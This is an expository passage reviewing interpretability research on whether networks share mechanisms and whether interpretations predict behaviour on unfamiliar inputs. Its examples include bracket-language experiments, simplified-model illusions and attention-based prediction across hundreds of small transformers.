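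Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to Méloux and colleagues with a narrower question, which is whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
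2. Check whether a variant's internal signals are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

If the networks work alike, the variant of the same network should be closer only about half of the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

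$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In 100 rounds, $s = 104$ gives a score of 0.96 and $s = 190$ gives 0.10.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six programs sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each program, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. The test could distinguish the two approaches even though every network was at least 96% accurate.

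On the task with John and Mary, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found similar circuits within each family and different ones across families. But the families were trained on different data, which could make their signals less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The test also isn't independent of the earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which parts they could change.

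### Cores shared across training runs

Schiffman looks for what stays the same when a network is retrained from a different starting point. The method finds a core, a small set of directions in a network's internal signals. A core is sufficient if the network still does the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

Schiffman first trained three transformers on sequences of four tokens in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a necessary and sufficient core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, yet linear transformations matched them with correlations near 0.99.

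This match is weaker evidence than it seems that the networks compute their predictions in the same way. An accurate network has to tell the four tokens apart, so if its three-dimensional core holds only the current token, the core contains four distinct points. Unless those points lie in a plane, a linear transformation can map them onto any other four points once both sets are centred. The correlation would then be close to 1 however the networks computed their predictions.

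Comparing the modular-addition networks is more informative. Their cores all learned to represent adding 1 as a set of rotations, but the frequencies differed from run to run. Their shared structure is therefore closer to McCracken and colleagues' general procedure than to one particular set of rotations.

Schiffman also studied subject–verb agreement in six language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. In each model, one direction late in the network was enough to choose between "is" and "are". The AUC was at least 0.91 when only this direction remained, at most 0.25 without it and at most 0.10 with its sign reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, reversing the sign lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

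Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is inevitable because all the models have to separate singular from plural subjects, but the correlation remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the nouns were singular or plural. The result identifies a variable the models share, but not the steps each model uses to compute it. Schiffman acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control don't fully describe a mechanism.

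The task with John and Mary comes closer to testing the steps. Schiffman found cores at two positions, the repeated name and the end of the sentence, and fitted a linear map from one to the other. When Schiffman swapped the core at the repeated name, a map from a different model predicted an average of 60% of the resulting change at the end of the sentence. The model's own map predicted 77%, and a control with a shuffled alignment between the models predicted 0%.

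GPT-2 shares part of this computation with LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen according to Schiffman's test, while Sun and Toneva's test separates GPT-2 from Pythia on the same task. The results are compatible because Schiffman didn't include Pythia and the two tests compare different signals. Running both tests on the same pairs of models would show whether they agree about which networks work alike.

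## Testing the rule on unfamiliar inputs

Two rules that agree on all of a network's training data may disagree on a new input, and the network's answer to that input can rule one of them out. Strings of brackets are a simple example. Suppose a network answers yes or no to each string. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The network might have learned either of these rules:

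- **Equal count.** Answer yes if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nesting.** Answer yes if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

The equal-count and nesting rules both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the equal-count rule accepts ")(". If the training data contain no strings like ")(", a network can get every training example right with either rule, so its accuracy on them doesn't show which one it learned.

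Of the roughly one million possible strings of 20 brackets, 184,756 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only 16,796 of those are nested. The rules therefore give different answers on 16% of all possible strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, had to deliberately leave these strings out of their training data.

Two different rules can happen to agree on ordinary data. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network might recognise the camera instead of the animal. The two rules would give different answers for a professional's photo of a pet cat.

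### Constructing separating inputs

If both rules are programs, the simplest method is to run them on every possible input, shortest first, until their outputs differ. If one rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requires correct nesting, this finds ")(" almost immediately. To get many inputs on which the rules differ, one can generate inputs that satisfy one rule and discard those that also satisfy the other. Li and colleagues shuffled equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarded the correctly nested strings.

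A solver can do the search when there are too many inputs to try. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a "distinguishing input" query. Given some examples and a rule that fits them, the solver looks for a second rule that also fits them and an input on which the two rules differ. One can then run the network on that input, add the input and the network's output to the examples, and repeat until the solver finds no such second rule. Nobody has to think of the second rule, but the solver can only find rules that its language can express.

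If the candidates are models that output probabilities, one can search by gradient ascent. Golan and colleagues used this to compare image classifiers as models of human vision. To find an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3, they started from random noise and changed the pixels to increase the score

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

If model A gives an image 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, and model B gives it 0.2 and 0.8, the image's disagreement score is 0.8. If B gave the same values as A, the score would be 0.1. A person who classifies a high-scoring image can't agree with both models, so their answer is evidence against at least one. The same method can compare two surrogate models of a network, using the network's output in place of the person's answer.

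*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds a search for counterexamples into rule extraction. The program keeps two simplified descriptions of a network, one based on its answers and one on its internal states. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it and corrects whichever description is wrong. One network, trained to recognise balanced brackets, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Random sampling with the same time limit found no such string. Another network recognised email addresses with perfect accuracy on 2,000 test strings but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

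A separating input can rule out one rule without confirming the other. If a network answers no to ")(", it isn't using equal count, but it might only be checking whether the first bracket is an opening one:

| String | Equal count | Nesting | First bracket opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (() | No | No | Yes |
| )( | Yes | No | No |
|)( | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these four strings, only "())(" separates nesting from both of the other rules. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that it is hard to design wrong strings that exclude every shortcut, and trains networks on a different task instead. After each bracket, the network must list all the symbols that could legally come next. This task needs only correct strings, and it separates the two main rules even on "(())". After the last bracket of that string, another closing bracket is illegal under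 nesting but legal under equal count, because an opening bracket might follow later.

### When a simplified model stops matching

A rule that closely matches a network on familiar inputs may not match it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this by simplifying one part of a network and comparing the result with the original. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then tested whether the models chose the right type of closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one.

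The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions in the queries and keys that varied most across 1,000 training strings.
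- **Clusters.** They replaced each query and key with the centre of a group of similar ones.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

The table compares the first and third with the original network. The test on new patterns follows *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023).

| Test strings | Original network | Four dimensions instead of 32 | One-hot attention |
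| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with other bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Many different predictions | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Many different predictions | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The version with fewer dimensions generalised worse than the network it was supposed to describe. It kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. Even with eight dimensions, it failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled. The training strings went no deeper than ten, so directions that matter only at greater depths would have varied little and been dropped. Using deeper strings to choose the directions might help, but that requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar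 inputs will matter.

One-hot attention, by contrast, handled deeply nested strings better than the original network did. In these strings, the original often gave the most attention to the right bracket but also attended to others. Suppose the right bracket is square and gets 40% of the attention, while three round brackets get 20% each. The round brackets together outweigh the square one, so the original may choose the wrong type. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the square bracket and gets the answer right. Someone who studied this version would expect the original to handle deep nesting better than it does.

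Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. On repeated words that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified network made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in the other languages.

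Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the next bracket. A third task, translating short commands into actions, showed no clear gap when a known verb appeared in new combinations and a small gap when the commands were longer. So a surrogate can pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another. These networks were all small, and simplifying several parts at once might have larger effects.

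### Which rule 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues asked whether a network's attention on familiar strings could predict its answers to unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 transformers on bracket strings that satisfied either both rules or neither. The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, random starting weights, order of training examples and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The team then gave them 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting:

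| Answers to the separating strings | Networks |
| --- | --- |
| Always yes, as equal count predicts | 66 |
| No at least 90% of the time, close to nesting | 28 |
| Yes or no depending on the first bracket | 18 |
| Anything else | 158 |

Li and colleagues describe the networks as clustering around systematic rules. Some of the 158 networks came close to following one, but only three followed the nesting rule on every separating string, so for many of the networks, neither rule is an accurate description.

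The 18 networks that judged strings by the first bracket show that a list of candidate rules can leave out one that networks use on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone checking candidates against familiar data would have rejected this rule, because it gets half of the incorrect familiar strings wrong. The networks didn't use it on those strings either. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay.

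Training data can also favour one rule even when both rules fit the data perfectly. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used the same task and changed how much "almost nested" or "almost equal" strings counted in training, which changed the share of networks that learned each rule.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked at a network's attention from the end of the string to predict which rule it would follow. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. An attention head tracks violations if its attention weights separate these positions from the rest, by favouring either group. They looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

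Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed nesting on more than half of the separating strings. Of all the networks that did this, 68% had such a head. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because just over half the strings was enough to count, and some training settings nearly always led to nesting anyway. With two layers and the strongest weight decay, every network learned nesting.

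A better test is to compare the heads with other ways of predicting the rule. The table gives the AUC for networks left out of the fitting. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction based on | Networks left out at random | All networks with one combination of depth and weight decay left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
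| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available, it is better to ignore the attention and look up the training settings. The heads become useful when the settings are new, but even then they do no better than general statistics that don't involve nesting, such as the largest attention weight. The result therefore shows that attention contains information about the rule, but it is weak evidence that tracking violations is the important part.

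The second task was forming English questions. To turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question, a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

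Li and colleagues studied 79 networks trained on questions of the first kind. In 59 of them, a head attended strongly to the main auxiliary, and 76% of those 59 preferred the grammatical rule on the new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too, and 67% of all 79. Such a head is therefore evidence that a network prefers the grammatical rule, but it is far from conclusive.

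### Predictive patterns that don't cause the behaviour

Li and colleagues then made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly. If tracking violations helps a network to follow nesting, this change should make it follow nesting less. That happened in networks with violation-detecting heads, which always favour violations. Networks with sign-matching heads, which favour violations only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, followed nesting more after the change. Their attention had therefore been making them follow nesting less, even though it predicted that they would follow it.

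This contrast appears when one classifies heads by their attention on the separating strings. But when the team classified them on familiar strings, as a real prediction requires, evening out the attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the separating ones. In the question-forming networks, evening out the attention of the heads that had predicted the grammatical rule changed the networks' use of that rule by less than one percentage point.

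An attention pattern can therefore accompany a rule without being part of how the network computes it. A pattern in one network is little help in predicting its behaviour on new inputs unless someone has compared many similar networks. To claim that the head carries out the rule, one also has to intervene on it, preferably on unfamiliar inputs. On familiar strings, making all the attention uniform lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a test on those strings alone would have made the heads look irrelevant.

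For these small networks, running the separating strings is a quicker and more reliable way to find out which rule a network follows than examining its attention. Predicting from attention would be more useful for a network whose future inputs nobody can list, but whether it works there is unknown. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simple tasks with known rules and on having hundreds of networks to compare.

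### Treating an interpretation as a prediction

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers treat interpretations as scientific hypotheses. An interpretation should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. They recommend tests on new data that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts, and they cite the bracket experiments as an example of confirming a link across many models. (Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers.)

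Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make a similar case with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Only the first would be a bias, and distinguishing them requires new sentences, such as one about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods has all three properties of being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that attention has none of them. The results from the bracket networks suggest that this judgment is a little harsh on prediction.

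A test along these lines has four steps:

1. **State the prediction first.** Write down the rule, the inputs and the result that would count against it. For example: "This network follows nesting, so it will answer no to at least 95% of strings with equal counts and incorrect nesting."
2. **Choose separating inputs.** Include inputs that separate the rule from each rival. For example, "())(" separates nesting from both equal count and the first-bracket rule, while ")(" separates it only from equal count. Keep other properties, such as length, within the range of the training data, so that a failure isn't simply due to longer strings.
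3. **Compare with controls.** Nesting gives no for every separating string, so a network that answers no to anything strange would get a perfect score. New strings with correct nesting would expose it. If the prediction comes from attention, compare it with one based on the training settings alone.
4. **Report failures.** Give the results for each kind of input separately, including those where the rule was wrong. If the failures suggest a better rule, test that rule on inputs that played no part in finding it.
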